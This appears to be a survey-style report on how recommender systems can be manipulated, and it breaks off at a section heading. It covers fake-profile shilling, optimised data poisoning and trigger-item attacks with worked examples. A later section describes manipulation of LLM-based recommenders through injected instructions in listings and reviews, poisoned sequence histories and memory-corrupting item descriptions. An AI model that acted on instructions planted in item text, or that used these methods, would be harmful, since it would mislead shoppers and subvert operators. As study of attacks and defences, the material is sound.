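# Recommender systems under malicious users and platforms: why they fail and what trustworthy designs need

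## What does a recommender take on trust?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger catalogue. Online shops use it to decide which products a visitor sees first, streaming services use it to fill the home screen, and social networks use it to assemble the feed. The idea predates the web. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that asked readers questions, sorted them into stereotypes and suggested books to match. *Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern line of research to Tapestry, a 1992 system whose makers coined the term "collaborative filtering". The paper also repeats an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that recommendations account for 35% of purchases on Amazon and 75% of viewing on Netflix.

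Influence on that scale gives people reasons to interfere with recommenders. Yet designers built most of them on the premise that accounts, feedback, item descriptions and the operator are all honest. This trusted-environment assumption enters at the first step, with the data.

### How a recommender works

A recommender starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. A filled cell records what the user did with the item, such as a star rating, a purchase, or a 1 for a click. In practice, nearly all the cells are empty, because nobody uses more than a small fraction of a large catalogue. The recommender guesses what belongs in the empty cells.

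| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Collaborative filtering predicts what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of others. The oldest version looks for neighbours, people whose past ratings are similar to that person's. For example, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev have all rated the same three films. Ana's ratings correlate strongly with Ben's and Dev's (0.97 with each) and are exactly opposite to Carla's (−1), so Ben and Dev are her nearest neighbours. The average of their ratings for film D, weighted by similarity, is 4.5 stars, so the system recommends D to Ana. The calculation does not consider the film's content or check that Ben and Dev are real people.

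Neighbour search becomes slow and unreliable when the table is huge and mostly empty. Many later systems instead learn a short list of numbers, a vector, for every user and every item, and predict a score by multiplying matching entries and adding the results (the dot product). A user with the vector (0.9, 0.1) and an item with (0.8, 0.3) get 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Training adjusts the vectors step by step to reduce the total error over the filled cells. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, write that total as the sum of ψ(f(u,i), r) over all recorded interactions, where f(u,i) is the prediction for user u and item i, r is the recorded feedback, and ψ measures the gap between them. Every user's predictions use the same item vectors, so when a new account rates film D, training changes D's vector and therefore D's predicted score for people who have no connection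 with that account.

Large platforms rarely stop at one score per item. X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, documents its For You feed as a sequence of steps. For posts by strangers, a first model turns the user's history into one vector and each post into another, and keeps the posts with the highest dot products. A larger model then takes these together with posts from followed accounts. For each post it estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, linger on it, block its author and so on, fifteen actions in all. The final score is a weighted sum:

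score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a block, a post with respective probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.001 scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20. A post that is more likely to be liked (0.15) but much less likely to be answered (0.001) or blocked (0.0001) scores 0.15 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.15 and ranks lower. Likes, clicks and watch time are engagement signals, meaning behaviour that the operator treats as a sign of preference.

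Another family of methods, content-based filtering, uses the item's description. If a reader finishes three articles about sailing, it recommends other articles about boats. Recent systems use a large language model (LLM) for this. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts LLM-based recommenders, which read item text or user history to choose or rank items, with older designs, which represent each item only by an ID and learn from who interacted with it. Many commercial systems combine methods from different families.

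Whatever method a recommender uses, its recommendations shape the data it is trained on next, because people can click only on what they see. An item with early exposure gathers data and gets more exposure, while a new one may wait a long time to be shown at all. This loop also means that a short burst of fake activity can have a lasting effect. If it puts an item in front of real people and some of them click, those clicks can keep the item recommended after the fake activity stops.

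### Five premises

The trusted-environment assumption comes apart into five premises, each of which somebody has a reason to break.

1. One account is one person. A seller who wants a product to look popular, or a political operation that wants a message to spread, can open accounts by the hundred.
2. Feedback reports real preference. People who take money for clicks, or who hope to sink a competitor, record opinions they do not hold.
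3. Item text and images are honest. Sellers write their own listings and earn more if the wording lifts an item up the ranking.
4. The operator ranks in the user's interest. The operator itself can break this one, since it earns money from attention, advertising and subscriptions.
5. The system described is the system running. Again it is the operator who can break it, because a flattering description costs less than a changed product and outsiders can seldom check.

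An attacker needs only ordinary access to break the assumptions about accounts, feedback and item text. *IndirectAD* (2025), a paper on promoting items through false data, assumes that the attacker can add users, for example by opening new Amazon accounts. *GuardAgent* (2026), a paper on recommenders built on language models, points out that merchants typically maintain their own titles and descriptions through tools the platform provides. Collaborative filtering, the standard method, cannot detect malicious users by itself, as *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) notes.

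X provides an example of each premise about the operator. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the code X released in 2023 multiplied the scores of authors with the paid blue checkmark by four for viewers who followed them and by two for other viewers. The 2025 release no longer runs those boosts, but checkmark status still goes into the ranking model with a weight that outsiders cannot see. That release contains thirty ranking weights, all zero by default, and X keeps the real values elsewhere. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the public copy then received two substantive updates in two and a half years. In January 2026 X published a rewritten version, and Musk promised monthly releases, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Even with an up-to-date copy, outsiders cannot confirm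 that it is the code X uses.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues come close to stating these premises when they describe a trustworthy "ecosystem" of users, items, providers and recommender. To deal with dishonest users, they propose authorising only trustworthy ones, people with accurate profiles whose behaviour reflects genuine preferences. This turns the assumption of honesty into an entry requirement. To enforce that requirement, an operator would already have to be able to tell sincere accounts from insincere ones, which is the original problem.

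### Why accuracy tests miss the problem

Researchers usually evaluate a recommender by hiding part of the ratings table, training on the rest, and checking whether the model ranks the hidden items near the top. Because the training and test data come from the same table, this measures how well the model predicts the recorded ratings, whether or not they are genuine. If 2% of the accounts are fake and all of them praise the same item, a random split puts fake ratings in the test set too, and a model that has learned to predict them scores higher.

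Hit rate at k (HR@k), a common measure in this literature, is how often an item of interest appears in the first k places of a recommendation list. In an accuracy test, the items of interest are those hidden from the recommender. In an attack study, HR@k is the share of genuine users whose top k recommendations include the attacker's target item. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), for instance, checks the lists of users whom the attacker does not control. From here on, HR@k means the attack version.

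The other measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), scores a list from 0 to 1 by how near the top the relevant items are. A relevant item at position i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, and nDCG is the total divided by the highest total any ordering could reach. Suppose a shop sells five items, Ana would want A and C, and an attacker is pushing E.

| Place | Points for a relevant item | Ana's list before | Ana's list after |
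|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | A (wanted) | A (wanted) |
| 2 | 0.63 | B | E |
| 3 | 0.50 | C (wanted) | C (wanted) |
| 4 | 0.43 | D | D |
| 5 | 0.39 | E | B |

Before the attack, the list scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The ideal order, with A and C in the first two places, would score 1.63, so nDCG is 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92. The attack swaps E, in last place, with B, in second, but nDCG stays at 0.92 because Ana wanted neither item. If the same swap happens to three of four real users, HR@2 for E rises from 0 to 0.75.

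Something similar happens with real data. Zhang and colleagues attacked a learned-vector recommender trained on MIND, a dataset of news reading, using fake accounts that also interacted with popular items as cover. Overall nDCG over the top 20 places fell from 0.0069 to 0.0067, about 3%, while the target's own score on that measure, normally close to zero, went up. An engineer watching only overall accuracy could have mistaken the drop for normal variation. The recommender was weak even before the attack, since nDCG can reach 1. The researchers had also limited its training, because longer training made the target's scores too small for comparing defences. For roughly three users in ten, the top item after the attack had not been in their earlier top 50, although retraining alone may explain some of that change.

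Gains and losses for different users can also cancel out in an average. In an example from the same survey, one user's three-item list goes from one relevant item to two while another's goes from two to one, so the average does not change. This is a problem for the survey's own definition of robustness, under which a system is robust if its test performance stays within a set tolerance for every disturbance of the training data up to a set size. If "performance" means overall accuracy and the tolerance is 5%, the attack on the news recommender does not count as a failure.

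### Threat models

An operator also has no clean copy of its own data to compare against, and *Towards Robust Recommendation* adds that data with known fake users are hard to get from live services. Researchers therefore stage attacks themselves and have to specify a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by these three things and by the stage of learning at which they occur.

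Attackers usually have simple aims. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separates targeted attacks, which promote or demote chosen items, from untargeted ones, which make the whole service worse. The attacker in *GuardAgent* has a secondary aim of staying hidden.

Most studies assume the attacker uses data poisoning, which means inserting false training data to change what a system learns. Against collaborative filtering, this generally involves fake profiles, which are accounts with behaviour invented to influence recommendations. The poisoning ratio measures the size of an attack as the share of accounts in the training data that the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues say studies focus on training because a collaborative filter can't serve new users or recommend new items until the operator updates the model.

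Papers label attackers' knowledge inconsistently. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. *IndirectAD* describes its attack as black-box but gives the attacker part of the training data or data from a closely related source, arguing that Amazon and Steam have published some of their data. Zhao and colleagues use nearly the same Amazon example to illustrate a gray-box attack. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* also calls its attack black-box, but its attacker gets feedback only from the recommendation lists shown to its fake accounts. Success rates from different papers can't be compared without checking what data and feedback each attacker had.

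### Noise, strategy and malice

A lot of bad data comes from users who mean no harm, such as someone who buys a present for a nephew or taps the wrong video on a bus. Zhang and colleagues call this natural noise, and it shows up fairly clearly in accuracy tests. When they simulated 10% random misclicks, the accuracy of the same learned-vector method fell by 22%, compared with 3% in the attack. The two experiments started from different baselines, so the ratio means little. But it makes sense that the misclicks lowered accuracy more, because random errors damage every prediction a bit, while a competent attacker disturbs as little as possible beyond the target.

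Strategic behaviour belongs to neither category. A strategic user is a real person who considers how the recommender will respond to her actions. For example, she may skip a song she enjoys so that the service will not offer ten more like it. Her feedback no longer simply reports her preferences, but she wants a better result for herself and need not harm anyone. A malicious user tries to mislead the system in ways that harm others. *A Model of a Trust-based Recommendation System on a Social Network* makes a similar distinction among agents who pass recommendations to one another. Random agents answer arbitrarily, selfish agents answer only where they have already received something in return, and malicious agents recommend what they would not use themselves.

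Random errors, strategic behaviour and malice need different remedies. More data can dilute random errors, and an operator can change strategic behaviour by changing what it rewards, but a malicious party will look for another weakness to exploit. The ratings table does not record intent, so a one-star rating looks the same whether a careless customer left it or a rival seller paid for it.

### What "trustworthy" means

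Surveys define trustworthiness broadly. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides it into explainability, fairness, privacy, robustness and user control. Zhao and colleagues leave out user control and add environmental well-being and accountability. Wang, Cui and colleagues include factuality, since a language model can generate false statements. Ge and colleagues define trust as one party's willingness to become vulnerable to another in the expectation of benefit, and the trusted party is the recommender. The five premises instead concern the trust that designers place in accounts, sellers and operators.

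A narrower usage of "trustworthy" predates these surveys. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) cites a paper titled "Toward trustworthy recommender systems" whose subtitle mentions only attack models and algorithm robustness. This report uses the narrower sense, in which a trustworthy recommender stays reliable when users, sellers or the operator act against the people it serves. Fairness and explanation matter here only where they affect that reliability. For example, Ge and colleagues warn that an explanation of what change would have altered a recommendation is as useful to an attacker as to a curious customer.

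## How can a few fake accounts change what other people are shown?

Under collaborative filtering, anyone who opens an account gains a small influence over other people's recommendations. The size of that influence depends on what the account rates. A table small enough to work through by hand shows how this happens.

### Two fake profiles, worked by hand

Suppose the film service from the earlier example adds film E, which Ana has not seen. Ben and Dev, whose tastes are close to hers, disliked it. The studio behind E then opens two accounts, copies Ana's ratings for A, B and C into both, and uses each to give E five stars.

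| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film E | Correlation with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Fake 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Fake 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The plain weighted average used earlier has a refinement that Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, took as their standard method:

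prediction = user's average + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] / Σ similarity

The sums run over the k most similar users who have rated the item. Subtracting each neighbour's average rating corrects for people who rate everything generously or harshly. Let k be 2.

Before the attack, Ana's neighbours are Ben and Dev. Ben gave E 2 stars, 1.25 below his average of 3.25. Dev gave it 1 star, 1.75 below his average of 2.75. Both are equally similar to Ana, so the weighted mean of their differences is −1.5. Ana's average is 3.33, so her predicted rating for E is 3.33 − 1.5 = 1.83 stars, and the service keeps E off her list.

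After the attack, the two fakes correlate perfectly with Ana and push Ben and Dev out of the neighbourhood. Each fake gave E 5 stars, which is 1.25 above its own average rating of 3.75. Adding 1.25 to Ana's average of 3.33 gives a predicted rating of 4.58 stars, and E goes to the top of her list.

Fake accounts influence Ana's recommendations by becoming her neighbours. Ana has not rated E, so ratings of E don't affect which accounts count as similar to her. A fake account can therefore gain weight by agreeing with her about A, B and C, and give E any rating. Two accounts that rated only E would have no films in common with Ana, so they would have no correlation with her and would not affect her recommendations. The fakes also have no effect on someone with Carla's tastes, because Lam and Riedl's version ignores negative correlations.

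Widening the neighbourhood to k = 4 helps a little. Ben and Dev return and the prediction falls to 3.23, still 1.4 stars above where it started. On real data, however, the attacks worked slightly better when Lam and Riedl raised k from 20 to 500.

### Attacks from public averages

The studio in the example knew Ana's ratings. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005), Burke, Mobasher and colleagues call this a perfect knowledge attack, because the fake profiles match real ones except on the target. They doubt that a real attacker could carry one out. Much of the early research studied how little an attacker needs to know.

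The first studies examined nearest-neighbour systems. *Promoting Recommendations* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002) scored an attack by how many of the target's predicted ratings it failed to move to the value the attacker wanted. A follow-up, *Collaborative Recommendation* (O'Mahony et al., 2004), divided robustness into the accuracy and the stability of recommendations when someone adds misleading ratings.

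Lam and Riedl then tried fake accounts whose ratings were based on statistics that an outsider could find or estimate. They used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their group runs. They chose 22 films as targets. One type of fake account rated the other films at random around the overall mean of 3.6 stars. A second type rated each film around that film's own average, which MovieLens displays. Both types gave the targets 5 stars.

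Adding 25 accounts of the second type raised the predicted ratings of the target films by 1.03 stars on average, compared with 0.50 for the first type. Before the attack, a typical user's top 40 contained 0.57 of the 22 target films. Afterwards it contained about 8, and with 100 fake accounts it contained between 11 and 12.

In these attacks, 25 fake accounts made up only 0.3% of the user base, and 100 made up 1.3%. This poisoning ratio doesn't measure how much each account does. Each fake account rated all 3,404 films, because practical recommenders discount a correlation based on few shared ratings, so the 100 accounts supplied a quarter of all the ratings in the table. Lam and Riedl acknowledge that an operator could easily spot accounts with so many ratings.

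They also tested item-based filtering, which compares columns of the table instead of rows. If people who liked film A also tended to like film E, the system recommends E to someone who liked A. An attacker fills in every entry of a fake row, but most of the entries in a column come from real users. The 100 accounts that had raised predictions by 1.30 stars in the user-based system raised them by 0.47 in the item-based one, and the average top 40 still held less than one target film. Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer the item-based method.

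That advantage shrank once researchers designed attacks for columns. In a small worked example by Burke and colleagues, five fake profiles rated the target book the same as books that one reader liked, and differently from books that she disliked. This raised the similarity between the target and her favourite book from −0.78 to 0.77. In practice an attacker would not know one reader's favourites, but can guess what a whole audience likes. The segment attack gives top marks to the target and to a few favourites of the intended audience, and bottom marks to everything else. *IndirectAD* traces this attack to *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005).

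Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, tested this attack on a smaller MovieLens dataset of 943 users. They targeted users who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of five horror films, including *Alien* and *Psycho*. About ten fake profiles raised the item-based system's predictions for those users by 0.6 stars. The average effect across all users was unremarkable, but that matters little to someone selling a horror film, who mainly needs to reach horror fans.

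O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre found in *Recommender Systems* (2005) that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the ratings. Mobasher's group concluded in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) that user-based and item-based methods were both highly vulnerable to particular attacks, and that hybrids of several methods might do better.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

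In all of these attacks a person thought up a template and a program filled it in. Defenders who work out the template can search for it, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, point out in their survey. Later attackers compute the fake data instead. Li and colleagues did this in 2016 for recommenders that learn a vector for each user and item, and many others followed. The survey's version of the problem has two levels, which in slightly simplified notation are:

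choose D_fake to maximise A(θ*)

where θ* = the θ that minimises L(θ; D_real + D_fake)

- D_real is the genuine data, and D_fake is the set of rows the attacker adds. The attacker's budget limits how many rows there are and how many items each contains.
- θ stands for everything the recommender learns, such as its user and item vectors.
- L is the usual total training error.
- θ* is the trained model that results when the operator minimises L on the combined data.
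- A measures the attacker's success, for example how high the trained model ranks the target for real users.

The lower line describes the operator training the model as usual, without error. The attacker chooses data that makes a correctly trained model give the answer the attacker wants.

The two levels make the problem computationally demanding, because every change to D_fake changes θ*. To see the effect of altering one fake click, the attacker would have to retrain the recommender. An outsider can't do that on a live platform, so the attacker trains a substitute model on whatever similar data is available. The attacker calculates how a small change to each entry in the fake rows would affect A, adjusts the entries to help the attack, retrains the substitute and repeats. The attacker then adds the fake rows to the real system's data. The attack can still work if the real system has a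 different design, because both models learn from the same patterns of who interacted with what.

HR@k is a poor choice for A in this procedure. Moving the target from 900th place to 30th leaves HR@20 at zero, so the program gets no sign that it is making progress. Attackers substitute a smooth quantity. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, minimise this loss, where s(u,i) is the model's score for user u and item i, and t is the target:

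loss = −Σ over users log [ exp(s(u,t)) / Σ over items exp(s(u,i)) ]

The fraction is the target's share of a user's total after the exponential widens the differences between scores. Suppose a user's scores are 3 and 1 for two ordinary items and 2 for the target. The target's share is 0.24 and the loss is 1.41. If the fake data raises the target's score to 4, its share becomes 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.35. Every small rise in the target's score lowers the loss, so the program can use the change in loss to direct each adjustment to the fake data.

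Wang and Du use this loss to train a network that generates fake profiles matched to a user's recorded age, gender or occupation, since a recommender that uses these details may gain little from ratings alone. They note that a few shortcut steps on a frozen substitute give results comparable to the ideal of retraining it after every batch of profiles, with much less computation.

A search like this finds a good attack, but not necessarily the best one. Even when it fails, a better attack may exist, and only a proof could rule that out.

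### Promotion through a trigger item

It is hard to promote a target item directly when it has little to do with what the intended audience likes. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, first posted in November 2025) describes an attack that uses a second item, the "trigger", which the audience would accept more readily. The fake accounts promote the trigger and also interact with the target, so that the recommender learns to associate the two.

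The vectors from the earlier example show why this can work. A real user with the vector (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.75 for the trigger item at (0.8, 0.3), but only 0.18 for the target item at (0.1, 0.9). Training on fake accounts that chose both items favours vectors that place the two close together. The trigger's many real interactions keep its vector in place, but the target has few, so its vector moves more easily. If the target moves to (0.5, 0.6), its score for the real user rises to 0.51 without that user doing anything.

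To find a trigger, the program takes each candidate item in turn, runs a single round of optimisation on the substitute model to promote it, and records how far the attack loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger. The program then fills the fake profiles with random interactions, adds the trigger and the target to each, and adjusts the rest to minimise a combined loss:

combined loss = α × (loss for the target) + (1 − α) × (loss for the trigger)

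The main experiments set α to 0.5 and used four public datasets: books and art supplies from Amazon, games from Steam, and films from MovieLens. The attacked recommenders were WRMF, which learns vectors from clicks and purchases, and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. WRMF was also the substitute throughout. The baseline was a 2020 attack by Tang and colleagues, which also adds optimised fake profiles but promotes the target directly.

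The table gives HR@20 for the target with WRMF at a poisoning ratio of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | No attack | Direct attack | *IndirectAD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon Arts | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

On Books, a ratio of 0.05% meant five fake accounts. The indirect attack reached an HR@20 of 0.38% there, and the direct attack again reached zero. The fake profiles also worked against the two neural networks, reaching an HR@20 of 0.76% on each for Books at the higher ratio.

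The attack moves the promoted item far up the rankings for a few receptive users and hardly at all for the rest. The Books percentages are consistent with a target group of about 1,050 readers, of whom 12 saw the promoted book in the first case and 4 in the second. In a related run on the same data, the book's average position was around 19,600 in a catalogue of 20,679.

It also needs an audience with something in common. The Books results above come from a cluster of readers with similar histories. When the audience was a random third of all readers instead, HR@20 fell from 1.14% to 0.40% at the higher ratio and from 0.38% to 0.01% at the lower one. In a mixed group, no single book appeals to most readers, so none can serve as the trigger.

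Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers chose the trigger simply by how much better it already ranked with the target group than with everyone else, the attack reached 0.53% on Books, about half the full effect. Direct promotion had achieved nothing there. Changing α from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to how much the target benefited, and the best result (1.04%) came at 0.1, where the program put nine tenths of the weight on promoting the trigger.

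The comparison with direct promotion is less reliable than the zeros make it look. In separate runs on Books with WRMF and randomly chosen readers, the direct attack scored 0.31% at the higher ratio and the indirect one 0.74%, a bit more than double. At a ratio of 0.05%, the scores were 0.15% and 0.19%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The MovieLens results are even less reliable, because the paper gives two sets of figures for the system without any attack, and three of the six gains on that dataset are smaller than the difference between the two sets.

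*IndirectAD* also describes 1% as the share of fake accounts that earlier attacks needed. Lam and Riedl achieved a large effect with 0.3% in 2004, but they attacked an older kind of recommender and their fake accounts rated every item in the catalogue.

Linking the trigger to the target leaves a trace because an unusual pair of items repeatedly appears together. The researchers tried two detectors and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake profile a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first detector, the published method Catch the Black Sheep, scored at most 0.22. It usually rated fake profiles as less suspicious than genuine ones, so the two were still distinguishable, and reversing its ranking would give an AUC of at least 0.78.

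The second detector adds up how often each pair of items in a profile occurs together across the dataset. It scored 0.72 against the original attack and 0.60 against direct promotion. In a relaxed version of the attack, only 30% of the fake profiles contained both items. The detector's score fell to 0.61, but HR@20 also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%. The fakes were then about as hard to detect as those used for direct promotion, but the attack's remaining advantage over direct promotion was within the variation between runs. Settings of 50% and 70% showed no steady trend, as might be expected with only ten fake accounts.

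An AUC of 0.72 would not be much use to an operator. Books has about 22,000 users, so flagging the most suspicious 1% would catch at least 210 genuine people, even if it caught all ten fakes. The experiments left out the cost of accounts and the fraud checks that a live platform would add.

### Why sparse data makes influence cheap

Ten fake accounts among thousands can have a large effect because most of the others have never rated the target item. A nearest-neighbour system predicts a rating using only neighbours who have rated the item, so the fakes' effect depends on how many genuine neighbours have done so, not on the total number of accounts. For film E, suppose that n genuine neighbours rate it 1.5 stars below their averages, two fakes rate it 1.25 above theirs, and all have equal weight. The fakes then raise the prediction by 2.75 × 2/(n + 2) stars, which is 1.38 stars when n is 2,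 0.25 when n is 20, and 0.03 when n is 200.

Learned vectors behave similarly, because training fits an item's vector to the interactions recorded for it. A poisoning ratio of 0.1% means ten fake accounts in the Books data and three in the MovieLens data. An average Books item has about 8 interactions, so ten fake accounts that all choose it supply more than half of the evidence about who likes it. An average MovieLens film has about 233 interactions, so three fake accounts supply little more than 1%. This difference in share probably explains much of the difference between the two datasets, although they also differ in other ways.

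Sparse user histories help the attacker too. The average person in the Books data has about 8 recorded interactions, so a fake profile has few to match. In the hand-worked table, three shared films were enough to give Ben and Dev the same correlation of 0.97 with Ana, although Ben and Dev had rated those films differently. Such matches often happen by chance, which is why there is a discount for few shared ratings.

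An obscure item is not always the easiest to push. In Lam and Riedl's user-based system, less popular targets gained more top-40 places, and popularity accounted for 87% of the variation. They found no such pattern in the item-based system, or in how far predicted ratings moved. In *IndirectAD*'s tests on Books with randomly chosen readers, moderately popular targets (the 75th to 95th percentile of clicks) gained 0.40 percentage points, while those between the 50th and 75th percentiles gained 0.09 and those in the bottom half gained 0.15. This is probably because a rarely clicked book initially ranks near the bottom of the catalogue, so a few interactions may move it up thousands of places and still leave it outside the top 20.

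New releases, like obscure items, have few ratings, but sellers have much more to gain from promoting them because new products often sell at a premium. Lam and Riedl advised operators to protect such items by seeding them with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

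## What new weaknesses appear when recommenders read text and keep memories?

A collaborative filter's only data about an item comes from the people who used it, so an attacker has to create fake users. Newer recommenders also use product descriptions, the order of customers' actions, and written notes about each customer. Each of these gives outsiders another way to influence the ranking, sometimes without fake accounts.

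### The seller's words as model input

An LLM-based recommender often works in two steps. A search step picks candidates, usually ten in the experiments of *SCI-Defense* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated listings. A language model then reads the customer's request and the text of every candidate, and ranks them. The model receives the seller's description and the operator's instructions as one stream of text, so a sentence in a listing can act as a command.

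Prompt injection is text that the model follows as an instruction, and an operator can at least search for it. Sellers also have subtler options. The attacks in *SCI-Defense* include adding testimonials to a listing, or adding a passage that looks like a reasoned comparison and ends in the seller's favour. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), a language model writes up to 60 words of ordinary-looking product copy, is told where the product then ranks, and tries again. The rules forbid any instruction to the recommender. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) describes a method that chooses the added words one at a time, balancing their effect on the ranking against readability. A filter that looks for commands would miss most of these attacks, and much of the added text resembles what copywriters have always written.

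Reviews carry the same risk, and they let an attacker write on a competitor's page. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that if a shopping assistant summarises customer reviews, an instruction hidden in one review could promote a product or discredit its rivals. The paper describes this threat but does not test it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead use generated reviews to make fake ratings more convincing, so their attacker still needs accounts.

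Editing an item's description does not always do much to promote it. *Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of edit on simulated recommenders that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each recommender ranked 100 candidates for each of 100 users. For music and films, the edited item reached the top 20 for between 0% and 22% of users, while a random ranking would have put it there for 20%. The paper does not report how often the item reached the top 20 before the edits, so they may have raised that share from almost zero. The recommenders also rewrite item text as they run, which probably weakens the effect of small edits.

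### Poisoned histories for generative recommenders

Generative recommenders produce recommendations directly, without a list of candidates. The operator converts each item's text or images into a code, a short series of numbers, and similar items may share their first numbers. In one Amazon dataset, a digital angle gauge is 104-196-253 and a digital caliper is 104-186-66. A language model learns from customers' histories written in these codes, then generates the next item's code one number at a time. OneRec, used by the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, is a recommender of this type.

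Because the model takes codes as input rather than sentences, a seller's wording has less direct influence. The weak assumptions here are the older ones about accounts and feedback, but attackers can now also exploit the order of events. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) added fake histories in which a popular item comes just before the target. The model learns that the target tends to follow the popular item and recommends it to people who have just used that item.

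The researchers paired rarely used targets with the 20 most popular items and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on fewer than 40,000 interactions per dataset. The table shows how many percentage points the target's HR@10 rose when 1% of the histories were fake, counting only customers whose latest interaction was with the popular item.

| Dataset | Random items, then target | Random items, popular item, target | Selected items, popular item, target |
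|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial goods | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens short videos | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

On the Amazon data, most of the effect comes from placing the popular item directly before the target. *AlignPoison* adds a way to choose the items that come earlier. The attacker sends short histories to the recommender and keeps those that already lead it to suggest the popular item, preferring histories made of items the recommender suggests often. This selection matters more when the attacker can add fewer fake histories. With 0.5% fake histories, the rise on industrial goods was 36.7 points, against 22.7 for the best alternative.

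If 2% of a shop's customers had just looked at the caliper, a rise of 52 points among them would be about one point across all customers. This partly helps the attacker, because an effect confined to one situation is harder to notice. Recommendations for other customers stayed nearly as accurate. Catch the Black Sheep, a detector that also failed against *IndirectAD*, flagged at most 1.2% of the fake users at a setting that flags 1% of genuine ones, which is about as good as picking accounts at random.

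The attack requires a service that accepts made-up histories and returns recommendations. In one test, 100 queries were almost enough, but an ordinary shop page doesn't accept made-up histories, so an outsider would have to build up each test history on a real account.

### Memories that outsiders can influence

A recommender agent keeps a memory, a set of notes in plain language that a model reads before ranking and revises afterwards. In AgentCF, a research system that several of these studies attack, items have memories as well as users. The system shows a simulated user two items, one of which the real person chose, and compares the simulated choice with the real one. A language model then revises the notes on both sides:

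(new user memory, new item memory) = revise(user memory, item memory, outcome)

Suppose the simulated Ana rejects a film that the real Ana watched. The model may then add a line to her notes about liking slow dramas and a line to the film's notes about the viewers who enjoy it. Later, it reads the film's notes before revising Ben's. The system can therefore record words from a product description as a customer's taste. The assumption that feedback reflects real preference then fails even if every customer is sincere.

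*Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents DrunkAgent, an attack on such systems. The attacker changes only the target item's description. One part of the new text makes the item attractive to the model, and another disrupts updates to the item's memory so that later interactions do not overwrite the first part. As in *IndirectAD*, a program tunes the attack on a substitute, here one built from Meta's Llama 3 model. The substitute reads a list of popular items with the target at the end, then ranks them for a user with no particular tastes. Text that succeeds in this test should appeal to many users.

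The researchers report that DrunkAgent outperformed earlier attacks, but Hao and colleagues got mixed results when they re-tested it on three memory-based systems with four types of product. In all three systems, the attack put a musical instrument product in the top 20 for 56% to 59% of users, compared with the 20% expected from a random order. For music, it reached 38% in one system. In the other eight combinations of system and product type, it reached 15% or less. Hao and colleagues were using DrunkAgent as a baseline for their own attack, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

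### Spread from one memory to another

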